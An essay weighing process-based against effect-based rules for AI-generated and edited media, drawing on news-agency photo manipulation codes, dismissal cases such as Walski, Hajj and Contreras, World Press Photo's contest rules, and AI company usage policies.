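# Should AI content rules target how content is made or what it does?

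## What it means to regulate the process or the effect

Newspapers, social media platforms, AI companies and legislatures all write rules about pictures, audio, video and text made with AI. Some rules restrict how content is made, such as by cloning a voice or generating a picture of a real person. Others restrict what content does, such as deceiving voters or humiliating someone. This choice is older than AI, and news photographers have argued for decades over whether an edit is wrong because of the tool used or because it changes what the picture means. People who regulate pipelines and car exhausts have their own literature on the same choice.

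A process rule applies to content because of how it was made, regardless of its effect. A newspaper that refuses all AI-generated pictures has a process rule, which excludes a generated picture of a bowl of fruit as well as one of a riot.

An effect rule applies to content because of what it does or is likely to do, regardless of how it was made. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban deceit, fraud and scams. The ban applies whether the scam is an email, a phone call or a forged photograph.

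A mixed rule applies only when a named process and a named effect are both present. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, prohibits automated calls or messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin. The clause does not cover a volunteer reading from a script or a robocall that discloses at the start that it is automated.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, draws nearly the same line for industrial safety in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019). He separates "means" rules (install this type of valve) from "ends" rules (keep sulphur dioxide below this level). Means rules may be easier for firms to follow and for inspectors to enforce. Ends rules leave firms more room to find their own methods, but regulators may struggle to monitor compliance.

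The word "deepfake" blurs the distinction between process and effect because its definitions vary. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects published definitions, some of which mention only the technique while others require deception. A law against "deepfakes" could therefore be a process rule or a mixed rule, depending on which definition it uses. The neutral sense is more useful, in which a deepfake is a realistic image, audio or video of a person or event, made or altered with AI, whether or not it deceives anyone.

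### Where the two kinds of rule part

Suppose a picture desk keeps a list of permitted and banned editing techniques. Each edit uses either a permitted or a banned technique, and it either changes what a viewer thinks the picture shows or doesn't, so there are four kinds of case.

| | Meaning unchanged | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted technique | Brightening a dim photograph; trimming a pause from a speech. Both kinds of rule allow it. | Darkening a suspect's face until he looks menacing; looping a real clip until a friendly touch looks like a grope. A process rule allows it and an effect rule forbids it. |
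| Banned technique | Erasing a stray bag from the edge of a photograph; using AI to dub a candidate's own words accurately into Spanish. A process rule forbids it and an effect rule allows it. | Copying extra missiles into a military photograph; generating a clip of a candidate confessing to a crime. Both kinds of rule forbid it. |

Regulating the process and regulating the effect give the same result for the brightened photograph and the extra missiles, but different results for the stray bag and the darkened face. Newsrooms have faced both kinds of hard case. Campbell (2014), in *The Integrity of the Image*, gathered the views of 45 photo editors, agency staff and other professionals in 15 countries for World Press Photo, the organisation behind a leading photojournalism contest. They agreed that adding or removing content in a news picture is always unacceptable, but that toning (changing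 brightness, contrast or colour without adding or removing objects) is fine if it is "minor". Photographers have lost their jobs for adding or removing content, in some cases when the change, as with the stray bag, barely affected the picture's meaning. Cases like the darkened face include *Time* magazine's 1994 cover, which used a darkened police photograph of O.J. Simpson, and a 1997 picture of the Luxor massacre site in which a Swiss tabloid recoloured standing water to look like flowing blood.

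Editors handle such cases by prohibiting "excessive" toning. The 2014 World Press Photo jury went further and treated toning that hid details as a change of content. But none of Campbell's respondents could say where minor toning becomes excessive, except that they judge it case by case. To make that judgment, editors have to consider what the edit did to the picture as well as which technique was used, which is close to applying an effect rule.

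A rule is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases, such as the accurate Spanish dub. It is under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. A loophole is a harmful case that the wording leaves out, and the looped clip is a loophole in any rule that mentions only AI, since looping is ordinary editing. (Misleading media of this low-tech sort are called cheap fakes.)

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thought that all rules produce this kind of misfit. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. It is a rule because officials apply it even in cases where it gives the wrong result. A picture editor who allows every removal that leaves an image's meaning unchanged has therefore replaced her process rule with an effect rule, and treats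 certain techniques only as grounds for suspicion.

Schauer also noticed that over-inclusion is easier to repair than under-inclusion. If a restaurant has a "No dogs allowed" sign, letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems to take less authority than using the sign to throw out a bear. Likewise, a moderator can excuse a harmless AI dub as an act of leniency, but deleting a looped clip under an AI-only rule punishes someone for something the rule didn't ban. Schauer hedges the point because it assumes that wrongly using power is worse than wrongly holding back. Still, it suggests that a platform can fix over-inclusion case by case but will usually have to rewrite the rule to close a loophole.

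### Why ban harmless things at all?

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, argue that a rule often shouldn't target the harm itself. Legislatures routinely ban innocent acts that usually go along with guilty ones. Driving through a red light on an empty road is illegal even though it hurts no one. New York once made it a crime to sell a magazine without its cover, because dishonest shops were returning the covers for a refund and selling the rest. On this view, a rule should be judged by how often it hits the innocent, how often it misses the guilty, how bad each mistake is, and how easy the banned act is to prove.

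They give an example in which 99% of coverless sales are frauds and courts convict when they are 99% sure the sale took place. The chance that a convicted seller did nothing really wrong is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or about 2%. A direct ban on fraud would have carried a risk of about 1%, so banning coverless sales instead adds only about one percentage point, and the seller knew the law anyway.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit for *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They classed 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, but most of those were benign or non-political, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. Even if half the deepfakes were harmful, a platform that removed every image it was 99% sure was AI-made would be removing something other than a harmful deepfake just over 50% of the time (1 − 0.5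 × 0.99). Campaigns also use AI openly. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) describes "soft-fakes", where the artifice is obvious and deliberate, and "deep roasts", which mock a candidate. A flat ban on AI-made content would remove both.

This counts against a broad process rule much more than against a narrow one. Livernoche and colleagues also found that realistic fabricated images, though less common, drew higher engagement. Some categories of AI content are far more dangerous than average. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) would reserve technology-specific rules for significant, well-evidenced harms attributable to the technology. Its example is AI-made sexual imagery of real people without their consent, where the harm is immediate, easy to inflict and hard to undo. The paper concedes that technical limits on such imagery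 have not fully worked so far, and that evasion is a constant risk with rules of this type.

Effect rules have a different weakness, which is that they are hard to enforce when the effect is hard to measure. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese points out that an outcome standard only works if somebody can specify, measure and monitor the outcome. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, even though those emissions can be measured at the tailpipe. No instrument measures how misled a voter is, so people who enforce effect rules on content mostly have to predict whether an average viewer would probably be fooled, and reasonable people will disagree.

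### Intent and consent

Two other things a rule can turn on look like effects and aren't.

A clip's effect can differ from its maker's intent. A satirist's clip can lose its caption after a few reposts and fool thousands of people, while a fraudster's clumsy fake may fool nobody. Campbell defines manipulation as a material change "designed to deceive or mislead", which makes intent part of the test, but an editor who has the original file can see the change but not the intent behind it. Courts also have trouble establishing intent. Schauer and Zeckhauser recount that Florida treats anyone with more than 28 grams of cocaine as a trafficker, whereas Illinois has a separate offence that requires proof of intent to sell. Illinois lets juries infer that intent from the quantity, however, so the two laws end up covering much the same people. Moderators applying a content rule about intent will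 probably also infer it, from how realistic the clip is and whether it carries a disclaimer.

Consent is a fact about the person shown. A fan who generates a flattering portrait of a singer without asking has ignored her consent but may have done no other harm. An actor who licenses his face to a seller of quack cures has consented, but the customers are still deceived. OpenAI's clause on likeness bans using a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent and in ways that could confuse authenticity. The image won't show whether the person consented, so whoever applies the clause has to find out another way.

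### Who writes the rules, and how far news photography is a guide

The organizations that write these rules have different powers. A newsroom can dismiss a photographer, and a contest can disqualify an entry. An AI developer can block an output, warn the user, or suspend or close the account. A legislature can create criminal offenses, allow lawsuits, order takedowns and require disclosure.

Platforms can remove a post, push it down the feed or label it. Research summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) separates process-based labels, which describe how content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. Labels get most of the attention in policy debates, but platforms report using them rarely. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, counted about 153 million moderation decisions that platforms had filed under "synthetic media" in an EU database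 by April 2026. Roughly 85% were removals, 12% were demotions and under 1% were labels. These figures are a rough guide at best, because platforms file the records themselves and the category does not prove that a platform acted because the content was synthetic.

News photography is a useful precedent because editors have long enforced a process rule, with careers at stake, and have had to defend it in public. Critics of the rule have also worked out the alternative. Campbell concludes that the debate should move from what images are to what they do.

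The likeness is weak in one important way, because an AI developer neither commissions content nor publishes it. It receives a request from a stranger and usually never learns where the output went. An editor employs or commissions the photographer and publishes the result, so she can ask for the RAW file (the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor) and ask what was in front of the lens. She also sees the caption and headline before readers do.

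The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this limits what a developer can do at the moment of generation. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) uses the example of a phishing email, which can read like any ordinary email because the malicious part is the linked page, which the model never sees. Someone spreading disinformation can likewise ask for accurate summaries of true stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A model that tries to judge effects will let bad requests through and refuse good ones. It also can't tell whether the person in a requested nude has consented, though in this case Narayanan and Kapoor think refusing all nudes is justified, even if that blocks some legitimate requests. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that the claim is too sweeping and that some safeguards do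 belong in the model. Since Narayanan and Kapoor accept one such safeguard for nudes, the two sides seem to disagree less than their titles suggest.

Unlike an editor, a developer has the account's history. Hundreds of requests, read together after the fact, can reveal a purpose that no single request shows. But a developer can't use a rule that depends only on whether AI was involved, because it always was. A developer that wants a process rule has to limit it to particular kinds of output, such as voices, realistic faces or campaign material.

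### Three questions for every rule

A process rule may miss cheap fakes and other content made with older techniques. An effect rule may miss harms that its drafters didn't list or that nobody can see until later. An assessment of either rule should also count the harmless cases it catches.

Process rules only partly deserve their reputation for being easier to check than effect rules. Sekwenz lists AI-generated subtitles, automated filters, synthetic voice correction and edited backgrounds, and someone has to decide which of these make a video "AI-generated". Cameras raise the same problem because, as Campbell notes, a digital camera captures only a third of the colour samples in a picture and software computes the rest. People who hold the source file or the logs can easily check how content was made, but this is quite hard for everyone else.

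Whether a rule targets process or effect, it matters how clearly the rule specifies the harm it is meant to prevent. In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Facebook's owner Meta, criticized Meta for basing its policy on how people create content. The Board wanted the company to name harms beyond users being misled, such as interference with the right to vote. A rule can be judged over-inclusive or under-inclusive only against its purpose, so if rule-makers never state that purpose, nobody can tell whether the ban on the Spanish dub is a mistake or intended.

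## News agency codes and the photographers dismissed under them

News organizations wrote many of their rules on altered photographs when they moved from film to computers. The Associated Press (AP), an American agency that sells text and pictures to newsrooms around the world, made the move in 1990. Its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, sent staff a short memo, reprinted in Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?*. The memo bans any change to a picture's content. Photographers may crop a picture, tone it in black and white, and burn or dodge it (darken or lighten part of the print). They may retouch only scratches and dust and make only minimal colour adjustments, and the caption must disclose any abnormal colour. Alabiso justified the ban by saying that pictures "must always tell the truth", but it applies whether or not a change makes the picture untrue.

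A later AP code, excerpted in CUNY's *Photo Ethics*, mentions Photoshop and allows the cloning tool, which copies one patch of a picture over another, only to remove dust and scratches. It also forbids photographers to obscure anyone's face, which would rule out blurring a face to protect a witness. Campbell found that some other organizations allow that kind of blurring.

The US National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) combined a rule about effect and a rule about method in one statement, which RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation* reproduces. The statement first calls it wrong to alter a photograph's content in a way "that deceives the public", and later condemns altering the "editorial content" of a photograph "in any degree". A photographer who erases a litter bin from the edge of a street scene has probably followed the first rule and broken the second, unless he can argue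 that a bin isn't editorial content. The later NPPA code quoted by CUNY forbids manipulation that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects, which is an effect rule. The NPPA has little power to enforce these rules. *Ethics in Photojournalism* (Bersak, 2006) points out that the worst it can do is expel a member, and that photographers don't need to be members to work.

Reuters, the London-based agency, went into far more detail. The 2011 version of Reuters' *Guide to Operations* has three main prohibitions, each followed by a reason in brackets. Photographers may not add or delete anything, because that changes the original content. They may not lighten, darken or blur excessively, because that misleads viewers by disguising parts of the picture. They may not manipulate colour excessively, because that changes the original lighting. Only the reason for the toning rule mentions misleading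 anyone. Photographers who materially alter a picture face dismissal. The guide then goes through Photoshop tool by tool:

| Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Cropping | Adding or deleting content |
| Adjusting levels as far as the ends of the histogram | Auto levels |
| Minor colour correction | Excessive change of colour tone |
| Sharpening the whole picture at fixed settings | Sharpening selected areas, or sharpening in the camera |
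| Subtle use of the burn tool; adjusting highlights and shadows | Excessive lightening or darkening; blurring |
| Cloning or healing to remove sensor dust | Cloning or healing for any other purpose; brushes and erasers |

An editor can check many of these entries without asking what the picture means. The exceptions are entries that use words like "subtle", "minor" and "excessive". Reuters avoids such words in one of its limits on toning, which requires that some visible trace of everything in the RAW file remain when a photographer burns a shadow. An editor can check this by comparing the RAW file with the edited one.

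A list of tools goes out of date, which Reuters recognized. Its guide describes the list as "not exhaustive" and names two people to ask about functions in the next version of Photoshop. A list can also treat edits differently even when their results look identical. According to Bersak, photographers who switched to digital cameras lost the ability to expose one frame several times. They could overlay separate shots on a computer, but most publications then insisted on calling the result a "photo-illustration". The Nikon D2x restored multiple exposure inside the camera, so photographers could again make a similar picture that counted as an ordinary news photograph.

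### Walski, Hajj and Contreras

On 30 March 2003, *Los Angeles Times* photographer Brian Walski was with British troops near Basra in Iraq. In one frame he took, a soldier gestured to a crowd of civilians to take cover, while in another the soldier wasn't gesturing but a man stood holding a child. Walski used his laptop to join the left side of one frame to the right side of the other, and sent the result to Los Angeles. The *Hartford Courant* ran the picture across six columns of its front page, and one of its employees noticed what looked like duplication. According to Poynter (2003), the *Courant*'s photography editor magnified the picture by about 600% and then called Los Angeles to ask for an investigation.

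Walski admitted the edit and the paper dismissed him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Editor's Note*, he combined the frames "to improve the composition", and the paper's policy forbade altering the content of news photographs. The note does not claim that the picture misled readers about the fighting. Colin Crawford, the paper's director of photography, did talk about readers, but about whether they could count on the paper's honesty.

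The Mexican photographer Pedro Meyer argued that the content was essentially unaltered and that Walski had only done what reporters do when they polish their prose. Frank Van Riper, a *Washington Post* photography columnist whom Bersak quotes, answered that a news photograph is more like a direct quotation, which a reporter may shorten but not reword. Bersak adds that the composite showed the soldier and the man in an exchange that never took place. Meyer is right that soldiers were directing civilians under fire that day, but a reader would also have falsely believed that this soldier was signalling to this man, so I don't think an effect rule would clearly have excused Walski.

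Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance covering Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah for Reuters, changed more in his pictures. In one of Beirut after an air strike, he cloned the smoke so that there was more of it and it looked darker. According to CJR's *Reuters takes a hit in the war* (2006), the devastation looked twice as bad as it was. In a second picture, he made an Israeli F-16 that had dropped one flare appear to drop three. Bloggers spotted the altered smoke, and Reuters stopped working with Hajj and withdrew all 920 of his photographs. Its global picture editor, Tom Szlukovenyi, said there was "no graver breach" of the agency's standards than deliberate manipulation (quoted in Fox News' *Reuters withdraws pictures doctored by photographer*).

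Hajj said he had been trying to remove dust marks, and he denied altering the F-16 picture at all. An internal inquiry found the manipulation deliberate but his motives "aesthetic, not political", according to EPUK's *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007). Reuters also sacked a picture editor.

Reuters changed its rules after the affair. CBS News' *A Short Step From Cleaning To Altering?* quotes the handbook as it stood at the time. It already banned additions and deletions, as well as cloning away anything but dust, so Hajj had broken the existing rules. It banned toning only where it misled the viewer by disguising parts of an image or changing its context. The new rules took away the excuse of removing dust by telling photographers to leave that job, where possible, to picture desks with calibrated screens. A photographer who cloned on a laptop would then have to explain why,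 whatever his intent. Reuters went further in 2015, when it stopped taking pictures processed from RAW files, even honest ones. The Baron's *Reuters bans raw photo formats* (2015) quotes a picture editor telling freelances to send only photographs that their cameras had saved as JPEGs, a format in which the camera's own software has already processed the image.

The Narciso Contreras case is the clearest example of a forbidden technique that barely changed a picture's meaning. In September 2013 he photographed a Syrian rebel fighter ducking for cover. A colleague's video camera lay on the ground in the lower left corner, and Contreras cloned bits of background over it because he thought it might distract viewers. He later told his editors. The Associated Press's *AP severs ties with photographer who altered work* (2014) reports that Santiago Lyon, AP's director of photography, accepted that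 the edit involved a corner of the image with little news importance. AP still cut ties with Contreras, and its spokesman Paul Colford, in *AP reacts to alteration of photo*, cited the clause against adding or subtracting any element.

AP's case against Contreras was that he had removed something from the photo, which was enough under its code. Even this edit arguably mattered to viewers, because a video camera beside a fighter shows that journalists were close by, and people sometimes behave differently in front of journalists. When they do, Reuters requires disclosure in the caption. AP didn't make that argument, though, and nobody suggested that the fighter was performing.

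### Toning, cropping and false captions

*Time* ran a darkened picture of O.J. Simpson after prosecutors had charged him with two murders. The artist, Matt Mahurin, also blurred the contours of Simpson's face and lightened the background. *Newsweek* ran the same photograph that week without those changes, so anyone at a news-stand could compare the two. The Moscow Times' *Time Magazine's OJ Art or Artifice* notes that the police identification numbers also shrank, though the cover is usually remembered as a case of toning.

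Critics attacked the cover on two grounds. John Durniak, a former *Time* photo editor, told The Seattle Times, in *Time Magazine Draws Fire For `Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994), that a picture becomes false "the minute you touch it". That objection would apply equally to an edit that made Simpson look kinder. Sheila Stainback of the National Association of Black Journalists asked why Simpson had to be darker, and thought the change played into a portrayal of black men as menacing. Her objection would apply equally to an unedited photograph taken in harsh light.

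*Time*'s managing editor, Jim Gaines, defended the cover as photo-illustration, in which an artist uses a photograph as raw material. In Time's *To Our Readers* (1994), he wrote that Mahurin had turned the mug shot into "an icon of tragedy", and that neither *Time* nor the artist had intended any racial implication or imputation of guilt. He also admitted that he had never been so wrong about how readers would receive a cover. Gaines has an answer to Stainback if the cover is judged by intent, but he has more or less conceded her point if it is judged by effect.

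After gunmen killed dozens of tourists, many of them Swiss, at a temple in Luxor, Egypt, the tabloid *Blick* and Swiss television each published a picture in which recolouring made a puddle look like blood. Both apologised, according to Swissinfo's *Seeing isn't believing* (2007). Nobody had added or removed an object, so under AP's memo or Reuters' guide an editor could condemn the picture only by calling the colour change more than minimal, or excessive. That seems a strange description of what was wrong with it, because a much larger colour shift, spread evenly over the whole scene, might have misled nobody.

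Photographers can also lose their jobs for toning. In 2006 the *Charlotte Observer* fired Patrick Schneider for turning the brownish sky behind a silhouetted fireman bright orange, according to Campbell. The picture still showed a fireman against the sky, and the change mostly affected its mood. Reuters justifies its colour rule by saying that excessive manipulation changes the original lighting, a reason that fits Schneider's sky better than the Luxor puddle.

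Every agency permits cropping, but it can mislead as much as changes to colour can, and "limited" cropping is as hard to define as minor toning. Swissinfo's *Faking it* describes a 2003 photograph of an Iraqi soldier surrounded by American soldiers, which an exhibition in Bern used to show how cropping can radically change what a picture appears to depict.

A photograph can mislead without being edited. In 2014 people campaigning for the return of schoolgirls kidnapped by Boko Haram in Nigeria circulated Ami Vitale's photographs, and the BBC used them too. The women in them were from Guinea-Bissau and had nothing to do with the kidnapping. Propagandists also passed off Ron Haviv's 1992 pictures of the Bosnian war as scenes from Ukraine. A forensic comparison with the original files would have found nothing wrong in either case. Campbell, who reports both, says this kind of manipulation calls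 for different strategies from those that deal with changed pixels.

An accurate photograph can also support opposite stories. Bersak quotes the photojournalist Peter Howe on pictures of American soldiers in Iraq with their arms full of money. The soldiers had taken the money from looters and were returning it, but another caption could make them look like looters.

Agencies have rules for this that cover captions and staging. Reuters requires captions to give the correct date and explain the circumstances, and it forbids photographers to move objects at a news scene or direct the people in it. These rules bind only Reuters' staff and freelancers, not a stranger who copies the picture two decades later and writes a new caption.

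### Wheeler and Gleason's tests

In 1995 the journalism scholars Tom Wheeler and Tim Gleason tried to combine the two approaches in an article that sets out a series of tests for what they call photofiction. Vallaeys (1998) excerpts the article at length in *A Stanford university CS 201 Project*.

An editor first applies two tests to decide whether a picture is photofiction. Under the viewfinder test, the picture must contain exactly the objects the photographer saw through the viewfinder, with none of them rearranged or substantially altered. Under the process test, the photographer must have used only methods that viewers know about or wouldn't be shocked to learn about. Cropping and fish-eye lenses both pass.

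If the picture fails, the editor asks whether the fiction is obvious. Wheeler and Gleason named this test after a *Spy* magazine cover of a pregnant Bruce Willis, which nobody could take for a real photograph. If the fiction isn't obvious, readers need to be told, and the editor uses two further tests to decide how prominently. The technical credibility test is whether the work is so seamless that it gives viewers no warning. The essence test is how much of the picture's meaning depends on the fiction. When *Rolling Stone* removed a handgun and holster from a cover photograph of the actor Don Johnson, a few words in the credit line would have been enough. When *New York Newsday* put the rival skaters Tonya Harding and Nancy Kerrigan side by side on the ice, fine print wouldn't have been enough because the picture's meaning depended entirely on the fiction.

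The Contreras and Simpson pictures come out like this:

| Test | Contreras's fighter | *Time*'s Simpson cover |
|---|---|---|
| Viewfinder | Fails, because he removed an object that was in the frame | Arguable: every object is still there, but the numbers shrank and the face changed |
| Process | Fails, because cloning out an object is outside accepted practice | Fails if the darkening misleads; burning is otherwise a standard method |
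| Obvious implausibility | Not obvious | Not obvious, in Wheeler and Gleason's own judgment |
| Technical credibility | Seamless enough to get past AP's photo desk | Convincing to anyone who hadn't seen the original |
| Essence of the image | A detail in a corner, so a small notice | The face is the picture, so a prominent notice |

Contreras's picture does worse than *Time*'s on the opening tests but much better on the essence test. A process rule and an effect rule therefore rank the pictures in opposite orders. Wheeler and Gleason get both rankings by asking about process first and then effect.

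Wheeler and Gleason's protocol might not have saved Contreras's job. The viewfinder test forbids removing material objects from an editorial photograph, and the examples where they settle for disclosure are covers and front-page composites, not war reports. A newspaper would also be unlikely to print "camera removed from lower left" under a picture of a firefight, because readers would ask why the photographer hadn't left it in.

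### Should agencies ban harmless edits?

The best argument for a strict ban is that altered photographs are hard to catch. Routine checks didn't catch Walski, Hajj or Contreras. A *Courant* employee happened to notice repeated figures in Walski's photograph, bloggers noticed repeated smoke in Hajj's, and Contreras told his editors himself. In *Digital Deception* (Johnston, 2003), Pete Souza of the *Chicago Tribune* wondered how many others had done what Walski did without being caught. When detection is unlikely, a penalty has to be severe to deter anyone. A clear rule also helps because a tired photographer on deadline can't talk himself into an exception. Walski told Johnston that there were "no gray areas" in his case.

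An agency also sells a whole archive, and its customers weren't at the scene and can't judge which edits mattered. The case of Allan Detrich, an Ohio newspaper photographer, shows why a small edit might make them doubt the rest. His editors reviewed the 947 photographs he had submitted in the first three months of 2007 and found that he had clearly doctored 79. Many of the changes were trivial, according to AJR, such as erasing tree limbs, light switches and cabinet knobs. But he also erased people, and he inserted a hockey puck into one sports picture and a basketball into another. An editor who had caught him removing a cabinet knob and let it go as harmless would have missed these more serious changes.

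Defenders of an effect rule can accept most of this and still object to how far agencies take it. The codes give certainty only about adding and removing elements. Editors must still judge toning and cropping case by case, and the Luxor picture shows how much can go wrong. An archive free of additions and removals can also still contain dishonest pictures. Meyer complained that the *Los Angeles Times* had punished Walski while keeping pictures of Iraqi children killed by American bombs off its front page. He went too far in calling the dismissal a cover for biased news, but he was right that a paper can mislead its readers with unaltered photographs.

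AP's treatment of Contreras's other work is the hardest part to defend. AP re-examined nearly 500 of his photographs, comparing them with his original files where it could, and Lyon said he was satisfied that no others had been altered. Colford reported that AP then withdrew them all from licensing anyway. They included six from the entry that had won AP a Pulitzer Prize. Doubt about the archive can justify a review, or pulling pictures while they are checked, as Reuters did with 920, but it can't easily justify withdrawing pictures that the agency has just cleared. Deterrence might justify it, but a photographer who saw what happened to Contreras after he told his editors has a good reason to keep quiet.

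A ban on adding or removing content still seems right for a news agency, which can demand the original file and whose customers rely on its assurance that a picture is accurate. But that doesn't mean every breach should end a photographer's career. AP could have kept the rule, corrected the picture publicly and suspended Contreras.

### The royal photograph and generative AI

In March 2024 the agencies applied their standards to a picture supplied by Kensington Palace, a family photograph of the Princess of Wales and her three children. It was her first official portrait since surgery that January. AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Getty Images distributed it and withdrew it within hours. AP pointed to an inconsistency in the alignment of Princess Charlotte's left hand. The princess apologised the next day and said she had edited the picture herself. The palace did not release the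 original.

The princess's photograph looked like another Contreras case, since the flaws around a sleeve were small and the picture still showed a mother sitting with her children. But after weeks of speculation about her health, people were treating it as evidence. Without the original, no editor could tell whether the edits were trivial, though AP's editors didn't have to, because AP bans altered content. AFP's standard, as quoted in The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is 'too edited'*, is closer to an effect rule because it forbids editing pictures "to give a misleading or false picture of events". An editor applying it strictly would have had to decide what a family portrait was evidence of. One answer, given in the same article, is that even family portraits of public figures become historical documents.

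Generative AI makes it easier to produce edits that news agencies had already prohibited, but the agencies didn't need a new principle to ban them. In August 2023 guidance, AP barred staff from using generative AI to add or remove elements in photographs, video or audio. Alabiso's memo had already banned such changes to photographs. Reuters' ban on additions and deletions applies regardless of the tool, so it covers an AI-generated missile as well as a cloned one.

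AP's 2023 guidance treats pictures from outside the agency differently. AP said it would not transmit AI-generated images it suspected or knew to be false depictions of reality, but could run one that was itself the subject of a news story if the caption clearly labeled it. For example, AP could run an AI-generated picture of an explosion that never happened in a story about the hoax, but could not present it as a picture of a real explosion.

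## World Press Photo's contest rules from darkroom standards to generative AI

World Press Photo's contest attracts thousands of photographers a year, who work under different codes or under none. For years the organisers relied on the industry's standards instead of writing their own. Their first rule on manipulation, which World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters* dates to 2009, banned changes to a picture's content and allowed only retouching that "conforms to currently accepted standards in the industry". According to World Press Photo's *Integrity of the Image Report*, each year's jury determined what those standards were. The jury could also ask for the original camera file or a scan of the negative.

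The rule assumed that the industry had accepted standards. According to Campbell, nobody had researched whether such standards existed until World Press Photo commissioned him to do so in 2014. By then, two disputes had shown how much the rule left open to interpretation.

### Rudik and Hansen

In 2010 the contest disqualified Stepan Rudik for removing a small detail from a photograph. He had also corrected the colour, straightened the tilt and darkened the edges of the frame. The contest did not object to those changes, although Campbell thinks they "made his image". The removal apparently altered the picture less than any of them.

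A reasonable defence of this is that a viewer can see that a picture is dark and moody and allow for it, but can't see what the photographer has erased. The defence is weaker when the viewer doesn't know how dark the scene really was.

Paul Hansen's photograph of a funeral procession in a narrow Gaza alley was the 2012 World Press Photo of the Year, but the strong side-lighting on the mourners' faces made people suspicious. Neal Krawetz, a computer scientist who specialises in forensics, wrote that the prize had gone to "a digital composite that was significantly reworked". According to *'Fake' World Press Photo isn't fake*, he reached that conclusion without access to the RAW file.

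Hansen denied it. Popular Science's *Was the 2013 World Press Photo Of The Year A Fake?* (2013) quotes his explanation that he had developed one RAW file at different densities and layered the results to get closer to what the eye sees in an unevenly lit alley. Popular Photography's *Experts Confirm “Integrity” of 2013 World Press Photo Award Winner* reports that he used three versions of the file. World Press Photo then asked experts to compare the RAW file with the winning picture. One of them, Eduard de Kam, found "a fair amount of post-production", with some areas lighter and others darker. But every pixel was in the same place in both files, The Local reported, and Hansen kept his prize.

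The comparison refuted the claim that Hansen had combined several photographs. It couldn't settle whether the light was too dramatic, because the rule set no limit on drama. Critics still called the picture "overcooked", which Campbell treats as a complaint about taste. He is right that a contest can't disqualify people for bad taste, but viewers may still come away with a false idea, even if a minor one, of how the light fell in that alley.

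Santiago Lyon chaired the jury that picked Hansen's photograph. About a year later, as AP's director of photography, he cut ties with Narciso Contreras for cloning a video camera out of the corner of a picture. The two decisions are consistent if the only test is whether the photographer added or removed anything.

Murabayashi (2014), in *This Contest Winner Looks Like a Movie Poster (And That’s Good)*, thought it should be possible in theory to define acceptable processing mathematically. A contest could certainly limit how far a pixel's colour or brightness may move, instead of relying on the jury's eye. But the Swiss tabloid that turned water into blood at Luxor recoloured only one puddle. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary corrections for bad light might well have allowed that change too, because the formula would not account for what a red puddle means at the site of a massacre.

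### What 45 picture professionals agreed on

Campbell approached 95 people in the 19 countries with the most entrants in the 2014 contest. Forty-five of them (47%), from 15 countries, gave interviews or answered by email. He also collected written codes, but received only two from organisations outside North America. Most newsrooms relied on unwritten convention or on the beliefs of whoever ran the photo desk.

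Respondents with no written code described the same norms as those who had one. Both groups ruled out adding or removing content and accepted only "minor" toning, but there was no agreed line between "minor" and "excessive". Respondents generally held nature and sports photographs to the same standard as news, but allowed almost anything in fashion.

Campbell calls this a de facto global consensus, which may be a little strong. More than half the people he approached did not take part, and he deliberately sought out top-quality organisations. An editor who tolerates the occasional erasure also has little reason to tell a researcher working for World Press Photo. And he mostly asked people who buy and check photographs, and photographers may think differently.

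When respondents tried to define "minor," they often used darkroom practice as the standard, so a digital adjustment was acceptable if photographers used to do the same thing with film.

### Two arguments against the darkroom standard

Campbell first argues that a standard based on darkroom practice would allow almost any manipulation, because skilled printers could produce nearly every kind of fake. Long before Photoshop, people put politicians' heads on other bodies and removed fallen rivals from group portraits. W. Eugene Smith, one of the most admired documentary photographers, spliced negatives together.

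An editor could reply that by darkroom standards she means the techniques respectable newspapers accepted, not everything a printer could do. That's fair, but she still has to ask what respectable newspapers accept, which the darkroom standard was supposed to settle.

Campbell's second argument is that a digital camera produces no original image that processing could depart from, only data that somebody has to process before anyone can see a picture. With film, light leaves an image that later prints can be compared with. A digital sensor records only the intensity of light, through a grid of coloured filters, and software then computes the missing colour, sets the white balance and reduces noise. For a JPEG, the camera does this itself, and typically increases the contrast and discards some detail in the brightest or darkest areas. A photographer who saves a RAW file makes those choices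 later.

This argument is strong against any rule that tells photographers to keep the "original" tones, but much weaker against the ban on adding and removing things. If the data contain a litter bin, every sensible way of processing them will show it, and a picture without it has lost something that was in the data. Campbell relies on this himself when he describes how experts check entries against RAW files.

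His alternative is to judge images by what they do. A photograph that readers will treat as evidence should meet stricter criteria than one meant as art or entertainment, and the criteria should cover its whole history, from the commission to the caption. Photographers would keep an audit trail in three parts:

- who they are and what they have done before
- who paid for the project and arranged access
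- what happened to the file after the shutter closed, with the untouched original kept alongside the edited version

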